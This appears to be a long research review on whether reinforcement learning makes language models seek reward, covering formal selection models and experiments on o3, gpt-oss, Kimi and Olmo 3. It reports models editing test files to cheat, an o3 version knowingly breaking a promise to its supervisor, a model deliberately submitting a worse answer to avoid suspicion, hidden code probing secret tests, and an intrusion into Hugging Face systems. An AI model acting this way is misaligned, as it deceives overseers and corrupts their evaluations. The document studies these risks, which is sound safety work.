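Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive a more general equation for how any trait changes in a single training step. Give each output a score $s$ for the trait, such as 1 if it contains reasoning about the grader and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which the step changes that output's probability. The average score $T$ then changes by

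$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\, \Delta s].$$

The first term, selection, is positive if the step favours outputs that have the trait. The second, transmission, measures changes in the score of the same output. This decomposition is the Price equation, which George Price derived in 1970 to describe evolution. If a step multiplies the probability of each attempt by $1 + \eta(R - \bar R)$, where $\eta$ is a small learning rate and $\bar R$ is the average reward, the selection term equals $\eta\, p(1-p)(q_r - q_h)$, which is the replicator equation again.

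The transmission term is zero for a trait that is visible in the text, because a sentence about hidden tests has the same content whichever version of the agent wrote it. But the term can be nonzero for a trait inside the network, because an update can change how the network represents something without changing the words. An agent could write the same message before and after an update for different reasons, and an equation that counts only written thoughts about graders would not capture that change in motive.

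Soubki and colleagues tested the selection term on a small language model (0.5 billion parameters). The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer attributed to another person. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of correct suggestions varied across runs from 10% to 90%. When at least half the suggestions were correct, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in tests. The changes calculated from the equation closely matched the measured changes.

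The reward did not explicitly include agreement with anyone. The model probably learned to copy suggestions that were right half the time because this was easier for it than improving its arithmetic. As in the two-strategy example, the two strategies competed, and the shortcut prevailed within 100 updates. Because this shortcut did not involve graders, the result supports the equations but does not show that reward-seeking spreads.

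The covariance also doesn't distinguish a trait that causes success from one that merely accompanies it. In another experiment, Soubki and colleagues gave a simple lookup-table policy a trait that had no effect on reward but tended to occur in good answers. The trait spread anyway, and it declined when they linked it to bad answers. If no available answer had the trait, training could not produce it. Reward reasoning could spread the same way if an agent tends to think about graders on the attempts where it works hardest.

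Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, another formal framework for studying why some traits become more common. The researchers use it to measure the training pressures behind such changes, which people have mostly discussed qualitatively, and they tested it empirically across training pipelines and models. If developers knew which pressures make misaligned traits spread, they could act on the cause.

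Agents can also gain a lot of reward by choosing better among strategies they already have. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning, finds that this selection can matter more than improving the strategies themselves. If that holds for long agentic tasks, and an agent already knows how to think about graders, selection can favour that strategy before the heuristic has improved much. The study also found that training can lead a model to use different strategies from pretraining for different problems. An agent may therefore end up using reward reasoning on some tasks and heuristics on others, which a single share $p$ cannot represent.

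### Many tasks at once

Training on many kinds of task changes the race if one strategy carries over between them better than the other. This is the main idea of *Physics of RL*. For each task $i$, its toy model writes the expected reward as, in the notation used here,

$$J_i = p_i\, q_{r,i} + (1 - p_i)\, q_{h,i}.$$

Both success rates can rise to 100%, and each rises faster the more often the agent uses its strategy. Three quantities determine the outcome. The skill gap is the initial difference between the success rates. Learnability is how quickly a strategy improves with practice. Transfer is how much training on one task changes behaviour on another. It can differ between the tendency to reason about reward, skill at that reasoning, and the heuristics.

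On a single task, training can favour reward-seeking in two ways. Reward-seeking may start with an advantage and keep it because the heuristic improves too slowly to catch up, or the two may start level and reward-seeking may improve faster. The second is possible because an agent that thinks about its grader might find effective strategies sooner. A commenter who liked this idea noted that the reverse is also plausible, since a motive tied to one kind of work may make the best methods for that work easier to notice.

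To see what transfer does, go back to the coding agent and give it $N$ kinds of task with the same numbers as before. Suppose each update to reward reasoning on one task has a tenth of its effect on every other task, while the heuristics don't transfer at all. If every task gets as much training as the single one did, reward reasoning spreads

$$1 + 0.1\,(N - 1)$$

times as fast, and the heuristics improve no faster than before. With 40 tasks, this factor is 4.9, and reward reasoning reaches even odds in about 3.4 time units, long before the heuristics catch up at 20. Seven tasks are enough to tip the balance.

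*Physics of RL* finds the same pattern in a fuller model. When reward-seeking has an initial advantage and transfers well while local skills hardly transfer, reward-seeking dominates above a critical number of tasks. This number is higher when reward-seeking starts out rarer. Plotted against the starting rate with logarithmic scales on both axes, the critical number follows a nearly straight line, so dividing the starting rate by a given factor multiplies the critical number by a roughly constant amount.

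The two-strategy example shows how such a boundary can arise. With a plain policy gradient, the time to even odds is roughly proportional to one over the starting rate. If reward reasoning is ten times rarer, it has to spread about ten times as fast to win, so the agent needs about ten times as many tasks. Under the replicator equation, a tenfold drop adds only about eight tasks, and the boundary would bend. The form of the learning rule could therefore greatly affect any forecast of when reward-seeking appears.

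*Physics of RL* also simulates up to 10,000 different tasks. Each task has a position in an abstract space, and training on one task affects nearby tasks most. The simulations use three arrangements of tasks, including one in 100 dimensions, and draw the starting rates and learning speeds at random. Reward-seeking still rises with task variety if it helps on average and transfers no worse than the heuristics. The critical numbers mean little because the simulations rescale each arrangement to keep them within a convenient range, but the slopes can be compared.

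### When variety makes no difference

The prediction depends heavily on how well task skill transfers. If the coding agent's heuristics transfer as well as its reward reasoning, then with 40 tasks reward reasoning spreads 4.9 times faster, but the heuristics also catch up 4.9 times faster. The two effects cancel, so reward reasoning stops at 17%, as it did with one task. This result is less favourable to reward-seeking than the simulations, partly because the example holds reward-seeking's success rate at 60%, while *Physics of RL* lets it improve with practice. If the heuristics transfer four-fifths as well, no number of tasks takes reward reasoning past about 30%.

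Some task skills transfer well between tasks without being reward-seeking. One commenter on *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, and checking one's work and planning are others. The toy model classes every attempt as reward-seeking or not, and its most striking results depend on the assumption that whatever isn't reward-seeking doesn't transfer. If general task skills are added as a third strategy, a greater variety of tasks favours general strategies over narrow ones, but it doesn't favour thinking about the grader over checking the work. The replicator equation favours whichever of those two succeeds more often, however many tasks there are.

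*Physics of RL* acknowledges several other unrealistic assumptions. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity, adds up transfer from different tasks linearly, and trains on all tasks in parallel, though a curriculum seemed to give the same conclusions. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't improve performance when the agent does think about reward. In practice, an agent that reasons about the tests still writes the code, so it benefits from better coding skills. This would make it harder for the heuristic to catch up and therefore favour reward-seeking. But skills could also transfer the other way. An agent that often thinks about whether the tests will include an empty file may learn to handle empty files by habit and no longer need to think about the tests.

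The model also assumes that thinking about the grader takes no effort. A commenter argued that accounting for this effort could favour either reward-seeking or task skill. If one reward-seeking skill can replace hundreds of separate heuristics, it's an efficient way to do well. If it only works on top of good local skills, an agent might do better to improve those skills and ignore the grader.

The type of grader may also limit how far reward-seeking transfers. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) restates the framework in terms of motives. A well-rewarded behaviour becomes more skilful and strengthens the motive behind it at the expense of other motives, and both effects carry over to similar tasks. Puria suggests that current models tend to satisfy automatic graders to the letter, and that this habit is partly confined to automatic grading because models can tell when a person is judging them.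 Suppose half of the 40 tasks have automatic graders and half have human ones, with no transfer between the halves. Reward reasoning then spreads 2.9 times as fast as on one task, instead of 4.9 times, which is still enough for it to win in this example.

### The same compute, spread more widely

So far, adding tasks has also meant adding training. A developer with a fixed budget who adds tasks has to train less on each one, which slows both the learning of heuristics and the direct reinforcement of reward reasoning on each task.

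In the coding example, whether variety still favours reward reasoning depends on the size of the budget. As before, a heuristic catches up after 20 time units of training on its own task, and only reward reasoning transfers. The table gives the share of attempts with reward reasoning at the end of training:

| Total training, in time units | One task | 40 tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 | 17% | 2% |
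| 400 | 17% | More than 99% |

In the longer training run, each of the 40 tasks gets 10 time units. The heuristics are still only halfway to 60%, while reward reasoning has benefited from training on all 40 tasks. In the shorter run, each task gets half a time unit. Reward reasoning is well ahead on success, but it hasn't had time to spread. Task variety therefore favours reward reasoning only when there is enough training for it to spread.

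Going by these numbers, a developer could also separate the effect of task variety from the effect of training quantity. Doubling the training on the same few tasks would give the heuristics more time to catch up, while doubling the number of tasks, with the same training on each, would strengthen reward reasoning without speeding up the heuristics. People who say that "more reinforcement learning" makes models seek reward could mean either change.

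### Where training starts

Developers rarely know how often a model thinks about its grader before reinforcement learning, but this can decide which of two equally successful strategies takes over. Geodesic, a research group that studies how training before this stage affects a model's alignment, illustrates this with a policy that has a weight $\theta_i$ for each strategy. A strategy with a higher weight is more likely. If strategy $i$ has probability $p_i$ and average reward $r_i$, a plain policy gradient changes its weight at the rate

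$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r).$$

Two strategies with the same reward have the same advantage over the average, $r_i - \bar r$, but the more common one has a higher probability $p_i$ and so gets a larger update. That makes it more common still, which makes the next update larger. Geodesic proves that if these are the two best strategies and a worse one remains, the ratio of the more common one's probability to the other's keeps growing.

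Suppose the coding agent checks its work thoroughly in 5% of attempts, reasons about the grader in 1%, and guesses in the other 94%. Checking and reward reasoning succeed equally often, and guessing does worse. By the time guessing has fallen to 5% of attempts, checking accounts for about 94% and reward reasoning for just over 1%. The ratio of checking to reward reasoning has risen from 5:1 to about 69:1, despite their equal success rates. Under the replicator equation, the ratio would have stayed at 5:1, and reward reasoning would have reached about 16% of attempts.

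A strategy that is more common at the start of training can also delay the learning of one that earns more reward. In another of Geodesic's examples, an agent can do a task faithfully and succeed 80% of the time, or use a hack that always works. The agent learns the hack if both are equally common at first, but if the hack is rare enough, it first learns to do the task faithfully. Because the hack still earns more, the agent eventually switches to it with enough further training. A good starting point may therefore be sufficient if the developer stops training before the switch.

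Chance makes this less reliable, because real training uses a limited sample of attempts at each step. When Geodesic simulated this with small batches and large updates, some runs that began from a favourable starting point happened to sample the hack early and learned it. Even when two strategies started with equal shares and earned the same reward, their final shares varied widely between runs. Larger batches and smaller updates reduced this variation.

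The same equations apply to motives, which reward normally affects only through behaviour. Geodesic considers an "aligned" pattern of thought and a "misaligned" one that lead to identical actions in training but different actions elsewhere. In the simulations, whichever pattern is more common at the start becomes dominant, but the rewards and actions during training look the same in every run. The company training the sales agent could therefore see a normal learning curve whether the agent came to care about customers or about the database. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* likewise argues that exploration determines which motives the reward can act on.

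Geodesic doesn't present its simulations as proof that language models behave this way. The simulations cover three strategies and one task, and they depend on one particular way of turning weights into probabilities. Geodesic cites an experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who built language models with known mixtures of behaviour and found similar dynamics during reinforcement learning, though those mixtures were also artificial.

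### Goals that outlast their training

An agent starts each new stage of training with what it learned in the previous one. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with small neural networks that learned to navigate mazes. Each maze contained a goal object with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other step. Some agents learned to pursue one object, and others learned to pursue one object and then a different one, with 3 million training steps for each object.

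The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen as a goal. Training had given the agents no reason to have consistent preferences between the objects in such pairs, but they mostly did. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

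After the second stage, the agents still favoured features of their first goal, even if those features no longer earned reward. If the two goals shared a feature, such as a shape, the second stage strengthened the preference for it, and the agent learned to value the new colour much less than it otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the stages could significantly change the final preferences.

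Shape usually mattered more than colour, and crosses mattered most. The reward was the same for any feature of the goal, so this preference came from the networks and how they learn. Brown and Young predicted much of the behaviour by simulating how a few hidden variables change under a policy gradient, with one set of rules for all the agents. Their method also worked for types of training sequence they had not used to fit it.

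A developer might first train a model on coding tasks with automatic tests and later on sales tasks. If the model learns in the first stage to aim for good recorded results, that aim also earns reward in the second. By analogy with the mazes, training would then strengthen that aim and make the model less likely to learn a new one, such as serving the customer. A model that first learned to do what people asked might keep that aim instead. The analogy is limited because the maze agents had no language and no concept of a grader, and a preference for crosses is much simpler than a motive. But it suggests that the order of training stages matters as well as their content.

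### What sparse rewards change

Sparse rewards slow the learning of task skills. *Select-to-Act* (2026), a paper on agents that follow written instructions, notes that the difficulty is greatest early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds. Sparse rewards also slow the spread of reward reasoning, which depends on the same successes, so slower learning of the heuristic does not necessarily favour reward-seeking. What follows is an inference from the equations above, not an experimental result.

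Take the single coding task again, where the heuristic catches up after 20 time units and reward reasoning ends at 17%. Now suppose a sparser reward makes the heuristic improve four times more slowly. The result depends on how much the same change slows the spread of reward reasoning:

| Slowdown of the heuristic | Slowdown of reward reasoning | Final share of reward reasoning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 times | 8 times | 4% |
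| 4 times | 4 times | 17% |
| 4 times | 2 times | 80% |

Sparse rewards favour reward-seeking only if they slow the learning of reward reasoning less than the learning of task skill. If they slow both equally, training takes longer but leads to the same result.

In many cases the two may suffer about equally. Suppose that thinking about the grader doubles an agent's chance of success, from 30% to 60% on a short task and from 0.3% to 0.6% on a long one. The gap on the long task is a hundredth as large, so reward reasoning spreads a hundred times more slowly. But by the results of Motwani and colleagues, the learning signal for the steps of the task shrinks along with the success rate too. (Versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation offset part of the shrinkage, for both strategies.)

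Reasoning about reward is less of a disadvantage if it finds a way to get reward without doing the task. As shown earlier, an agent that can exploit a flaw in a share $e$ of cases gains $e(1-p)$ over an honest agent that succeeds with probability $p$. Suppose the flaw affects 2% of tasks and looking for it costs nothing. If honest work succeeds 60% of the time, exploiting the flaw adds 0.8 percentage points. If honest work succeeds 0.5% of the time, exploiting the flaw adds about 2 points and makes the agent about five times as successful. The flaw then accounts for four-fifths of the successes that training reinforces.

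This seems the most plausible way for sparse rewards to produce reward-seeking. It requires tasks that are very hard to do but easy to fake, and the flaws that make them easy to fake have to vary. If every task has the same flaw, a narrow habit of exploiting it would earn as much reward as reward-seeking and form sooner. Developers can remove much of the effect by starting with easier tasks, since the advantage of cheating shrinks as honest work starts to succeed.

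Transfer between tasks can also help reward reasoning, though it helps checking the work just as much. Sparse rewards could also hold back reward reasoning more than ordinary skills. Reward reasoning usually starts out rare, and a rare strategy on a task with rare success almost never gets reinforced. If an agent reasons about its grader in 1% of attempts and succeeds in 1% of those, it does both in only one attempt in 10,000. An agent also can't learn much about what its grader rewards if nearly every attempt gets a zero. Giving partial credit for each passing test provides far more information about the grader, which could help an agent model it, but it also helps the agent learn ordinary skills faster.

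Delay matters here mainly because it leaves the agent with less training. At 100 renewals a month and 512 episodes per update, a company would complete fewer than five updates in two years. So few updates are unlikely to change any habit much, whether rare or common. The sales agent's attitude to its grader would mostly come from earlier training, probably on coding and mathematics problems that a script can grade within minutes. If the agent does care about the database row, the 90-day reward may have contributed little to that.

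Experiments could separate these effects. *Physics of RL* proposes training small language models while controlling how often they reason about reward and how much that reasoning helps, then measuring how it spreads on single tasks and on sets of tasks. Researchers could run the same tasks twice, once with partial credit and once with an all-or-nothing reward, and compare how much the all-or-nothing reward slows the learning of each strategy.

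## Do trained models side with their grader?

Højmark and colleagues tested whether trained models seek reward by giving them false beliefs about their grader and observing whether their behaviour changed to match. They tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run, and two open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5.

One easier but less reliable way to look for reward-seeking is to read what a model writes while it reasons. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two o3 versions wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts but aimed their final actions at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, a model acted on the grader's preference without writing about the grader. Even when a model writes about its grader, the reasoning often doesn't lead clearly to what it does next.

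Another way to test this is to state in the prompt what the grader rewards and see whether the model complies. But a capable model may not believe the statement, or may suspect a test. In one hand-picked transcript, a model had to side with either the users or the grader. It chose the users because it expected graders to reward that. The model was seeking reward, but its choice alone would have made it look loyal to users.

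### Planting a belief

Højmark and colleagues instead used synthetic document finetuning, an extra round of training on AI-written documents that treat a false claim as true. The model learns to predict the text, as in pretraining, and picks up the claim much as it earlier picked up facts about the world.

The claims concerned three style choices in the programming language Python: whether to build a list in a single expression (a list comprehension) or step by step in a loop, whether to put text in single or double quotation marks, and whether to catch an error and carry on or stop at once. Neither option is correct in general, so a model has little reason to switch except to match someone's preference.

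For each claim, the researchers described a world in which it was true. A language model split the description into separate facts and expanded them into about 4,600 documents, or ten million tokens. One document is a video script stating that solutions with list comprehensions pass 96% of code quality checks. Another is the transcript of an invented company meeting where OpenAI's leadership declares double quotes a matter of core values. The documents describe only what graders and people prefer. If they had shown AI models writing comprehensions, a model trained on them might have copied that behavior without being influenced by anyone's preferences.

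In early trials, models answered questions about the planted facts correctly but often didn't use them when writing code. The usual method of planting facts includes two features that stop models from bringing them up where they don't belong. Removing both made the facts easier to recall, but on some tasks models still seldom recalled them.

### Why one belief is not enough

Suppose a model learns that its grader rewards list comprehensions and starts to write more of them. It may want a high score from the grader, or it may have inferred that users like list comprehensions, since whoever built the grader presumably had a reason to reward them.

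In their first experiments, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then used documents to teach it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, so it wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. Because of it, a model's style shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described, so the shift didn't show whom the model was trying to please.

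The researchers solved this by teaching two opposed preferences at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and that another authority $D$ prefers its opposite, $\neg f$. A second copy learns the reverse. If $R$ is the share of answers that have the feature, then

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

Here are four imaginary models that wrote comprehensions half the time before the experiment:

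| Model | Grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops | Grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions | Grader gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Follows the grader | 90% | 10% | +80 points |
| Follows users | 10% | 90% | −80 points |
| Follows both equally | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Ignores both | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The gap compares two influences, so it can't distinguish a model that cares equally about both authorities from one that cares about neither.

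A difference in percentages also understates changes near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move. For most comparisons, the researchers therefore used log-odds, on which going from 50% to 60% counts about as much as going from 90% to 93%. Suppose that on this scale the grader's preference pulls the model's style by $g$ and the other authority's preference pulls it by $d$, and that the pulls simply add up. With a starting level of $b$, the gap is

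$$\Delta = (b + g - d) - (b - g + d) = 2(g - d).$$

So the gap can grow because the grader's influence has increased or because its rival's has decreased.

The grader in the documents is an automatic OpenAI system that scores code during training. The three competing authorities are the worldwide community of people who use AI to write code, OpenAI's leadership, and an invented EU law called the Digital Code Clarity Act. The researchers included the law as a control because they expected a model to care least about it while coding. The four authorities form six pairs, three of which include the grader.

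### Models with known loyalties

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues built three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known loyalties. For each version, they gave the model tasks in which users, the grader and OpenAI's leadership favored different actions, and told it which of the three to act for. They kept the attempts that followed this instruction and had the model rewrite its reasoning so that pleasing the chosen party looked like its own aim rather than an order. They then trained the model on the rewritten attempts.

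The measurement identified all three loyalties on short Python problems. For example, when the documents put the grader and users in conflict, the grader-pleasing model's use of comprehensions differed by 81 percentage points between the two conditions.

The method did worse with the user-pleasing model. On three of the four sets of coding tasks, this model leaned slightly towards the grader when the grader and user conflicted. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model rather than the method, because separate tests showed that it had learned its loyalty least well. The original gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader before this training, and the gaps moved towards users afterwards. This explanation is plausible, but it means the method is better at detecting changes in a model than at identifying the authority the model cares about most.

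The researchers acknowledge another weakness in the check. They planted the loyalties with a fairly small set of examples, which may have taught the models surface habits instead of deep preferences. A method that detects such habits might miss deep preferences.

### Across an o3 training run

The o3 versions came from a run that trained for capability, without safety training. Højmark and colleagues made 36 finetuned models from each of the four versions, one for every combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They tested these models on 14 sets of coding tasks. Ten of the sets involved an ethical problem, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but they scored only the style of the code.

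The average gap in the grader's favour trended upwards over the run, whether the grader was compared with users, leadership or EU law. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little. Greater obedience to whatever the documents described would not alone explain why the change favoured the grader.

Users, leadership and the law could instead have lost influence equally. By the formula above, that would also widen the grader's gaps and leave the gaps among those three flat. The control makes this unlikely, because the grader's gap also grew over an invented law about loops, which presumably had little influence to lose.

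The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task called Broken Promises. On programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, and on coding tasks combined with a moral dilemma, the gap grew for some pairs of authorities and was uncertain or slightly negative for others. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The models may seek reward less on these tasks, or they may fail to recall the planted facts.

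This uncertainty matters for long tasks because the researchers suspect that complex settings generally make recall less reliable. An agent that handles renewals for 90 days might care a lot about its grader and still show no gap if nothing in its work reminds it of the documents.

Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations for the trend, including that later versions might absorb documents better, or might reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. They found none that accounted for the results. But all the evidence of an upward trend comes from a single training run.

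### Keeping a promise when it pays

A model's choice of quotation marks matters little, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment with honesty. In the Broken Promises scenario, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model then finds that it can't finish its coding task without it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and leadership that demands honesty. Another set described the reverse.

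The results are the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing about doubled the early version's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. Each figure is based on about 300 attempts, so chance in the sampled answers can't explain a difference this large.

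Before it read any documents, the late version already broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing therefore changed little, and nearly all of the gap came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. This is evidence against the explanation that the model simply had a habit of finishing tasks by any means, because information about a grader wouldn't affect such a habit. The late version behaved as if it had already assumed that the grader rewarded finishing, which is a sensible guess for a model whose code gets tested automatically.

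The 9% result is as troubling as the 87% result because the model's honesty depended on who was rewarding it. In the 9% condition, the model kept its promise although the documents described a leadership that wanted the task done. An evaluator who saw only this behaviour would call the model honest.

The early version is harder to interpret, because both sets of documents lowered its rate of broken promises well below its starting level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the model more honest regardless of the grader's preferences. This side effect of the method doesn't explain the difference between the two conditions, since both sets dealt with honesty.

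In one hand-picked transcript, the late version notes in its reasoning that leadership treats a broken commitment as a serious failure. It then concludes that honestly giving up would fail the unit tests, and decides to make the commitment but use the tool anyway, which it calls "explicit deception".

The same finetuned models also took a test in which they faced bad consequences unless they falsified figures in a report to a regulator. Again, the early version's behaviour depended only slightly on what it believed about the grader, while the late version's depended on it heavily.

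None of these o3 versions is the one OpenAI released, which did go through safety training. A reader who commented on Højmark and colleagues' summary expected safety training to strengthen the leadership's influence, but also noted that gpt-oss-120b leans towards the grader despite its safety training. So safety training doesn't necessarily remove the tendency, though this example doesn't show how much the training reduces it.

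### Models trained to cheat

If the measurement works, it should give high scores to models that cheat on their tests in many different ways. Redwood Research had trained two such models, one from gpt-oss-120b and one from Kimi K2.5. Redwood rewarded both on coding tasks whenever their solutions passed the unit tests, without supervising how they passed, and both learned to edit the test files.

Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on short Python problems. These are the gaps for list comprehensions, averaged over the grader's three rivals:

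| Model | Original | After training that rewarded cheating |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned editing test files. A model that had learned only to edit test files would have no reason to change its quotation marks or loops to suit a grader, so the increase suggests that at least the gpt-oss-120b model learned something broader. Redwood Research independently had the impression that this model picked up reward-seeking faster than the Kimi model and reasoned about it more openly.

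The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 is harder to interpret. The documents were about OpenAI's grader and OpenAI's leadership, and there is no particular reason to expect a model from another company to care about either. On Broken Promises, its gaps in the grader's favour were smaller or negative after the training, with wide margins of error, mainly because Kimi almost never used one of the three style features there.

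The comparison also doesn't show what caused the increase. Each cheating model had gone through more reinforcement learning than its original and had also found that cheating earned reward. A third version, given the same amount of training but with tests it couldn't edit, would show how much of the increase came from the cheating.

### Grader awareness inside Claude

Anthropic has looked for thoughts about graders in its models' internal activity, where they may appear even if a model never writes them down. It published the results in system cards, which are developers' reports on a new model's abilities and risks. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

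This figure measures how often a monitor detected grader awareness, not what the model did with that awareness. A student can know that an exam counts towards a grade and still answer the questions out of interest. Højmark and colleagues make the same distinction in their shorter account, calling the Anthropic findings evidence of grader awareness and not direct measurements of reward-seeking.

The system card for Claude Fable 5 goes further by reporting an experiment that changed the model's internal activity. Anthropic first used probes, simple classifiers that read information from this activity, and found that the model represented easily exploited environments differently from those that were hard to exploit. This difference grew during training, as did unwritten reasoning about graders. Anthropic then altered the model's activity while it worked, to steer it away from its representation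 of the grader. The model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

So the representation affected the model's behaviour and helped the model earn reward, but the effects were modest. The system card describes them as mainly superficial, in a passage quoted by the same commenter on Højmark and colleagues' summary. Steering reduced certain habits of style and presentation that graders encourage but that aren't obviously desirable. It didn't cause any egregious increase in misaligned behaviour, which suggests that the model's good conduct didn't depend on believing that a grader was watching, at least in the situations Anthropic tested.

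Grader awareness usually seemed to be a passive belief that someone would grade the work, though in some cases the model appeared to act deliberately to satisfy the grader. It was concentrated in coding environments with exploitable graders and weaker in ordinary use. When Anthropic made training environments look more like ordinary use, some of the same coding habits changed substantially, while grader awareness fell only modestly, if at all. Something other than thoughts about graders must therefore contribute to those habits.

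The internal evidence and the o3 results are compatible. Anthropic suppressed a representation in a model that already shared many aims with its developers, while Højmark and colleagues told a model without safety training that its grader and its developers disagreed. A model may side with its grader when the grader and the developers disagree, even if it rarely has to choose between them.

Højmark and colleagues cite two cases that illustrate such a choice. In the first, described in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". In the second, from METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its early submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. These cases can't show how common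 the tendency is or whether training increased it.

### The replication on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 4, 2026), vigji tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, a family of fully open models. The work was a project for ARENA, a training course in AI alignment research. Vigji compared versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides the reward, and did not find the effect.

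Olmo 3 is a good choice for such a test because outsiders can study its stages of training one at a time. Ai2, the institute that made it, promises in its announcement, *Olmo 3*, to give access to the whole development process, including the training data. Only OpenAI and its partners can study o3 this way. Vigji also published the code, the documents and every result, so others can check the work.

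The models differ in size. Olmo 3 comes in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, according to Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*. Gpt-oss-120b has around 120 billion, and OpenAI has never published o3's size. A smaller model may have a less precise concept of a grader, or may fail to connect a planted fact with its task. But size can't fully explain the different results, because Kimi K2.5 is several times larger than gpt-oss-120b and showed a much smaller gap both before and after Redwood Research trained it.

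The amount and variety of training may matter more. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes reinforcement learning on code with test cases as the grader and a variant of GRPO as the algorithm. In this setup, the model gains little from modelling the grader if the tests are sound and it can't see or edit them. The late o3 version came from a production run at OpenAI, which probably involved more training on a wider range of tasks, though OpenAI hasn't published the details. *Physics of RL* predicts that variety can favour reward-seeking. The contrast between o3 and Olmo 3 fits that prediction, but the models differ in too many ways for the comparison to test it.

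Another study, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, found that reinforcement learning did make Olmo 3 remark more often that it might be taking part in an evaluation. Such remarks were almost absent in pretraining, became much more common when the model learned from worked examples, fell sharply when it learned from preferences between pairs of answers, and rose again with RLVR. About three more weeks of RLVR, which turned the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1, roughly doubled their frequency. So RLVR seems able to make a model more aware of tests without making it side with its grader, at least not enough for vigji to detect.

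How large an effect a replication can detect depends on how many answers it samples. A change in the grader gap involves four rates, two before training and two after. If each rate is near 50% and rests on $n$ independent answers, the standard error of the change is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 300 answers per rate, this is almost six percentage points. If researchers count a change as real when it exceeds two standard errors, they will detect changes of different sizes about this often:

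| True change in the gap | 300 answers per rate | 1,000 answers per rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| 62 points, as in o3 on Broken Promises | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 13 points, the average change in Kimi K2.5 | 60% | 98% |
| 7 points, as in Kimi K2.5 with the grader against users | 22% | 58% |

These figures are optimistic because they leave out differences between finetuning runs. Even a small replication should detect an effect as large as the one on o3's promises, if the models came to hold the planted beliefs, but it could easily miss one as small as Kimi K2.5's.

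Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. They warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the setup needs more work. A null result is more convincing if the same setup can detect a loyalty to the grader that researchers have deliberately planted in that model.

None of these studies varied how sparse or how late the reward was, so this possible cause of their disagreement remains untested. Højmark and colleagues compared different amounts of training on o3, and compared ordinary models with ones that had learned to cheat. Vigji compared a model before and after RLVR, and Anthropic observed its own models during training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that rewarding outcomes is the main cause of reward-seeking, but they had no version of o3 rewarded step by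 step for comparison. Their test tasks were also mostly short and simple. The results therefore can't show whether a 90-day wait, or a reward that comes only at the end, would make a sales agent care more about its grader or less.

Two days after vigji's post, Alexander Meinke, who supervised the o3 study, wrote in *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. He points to an incident in which models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a high score. Training had surely never rewarded that act, so he attributes it to a general desire to score well. He sometimes prefers the term "grader-sycophancy", because a model may want to please whatever overseer it imagines without thinking about training rewards.

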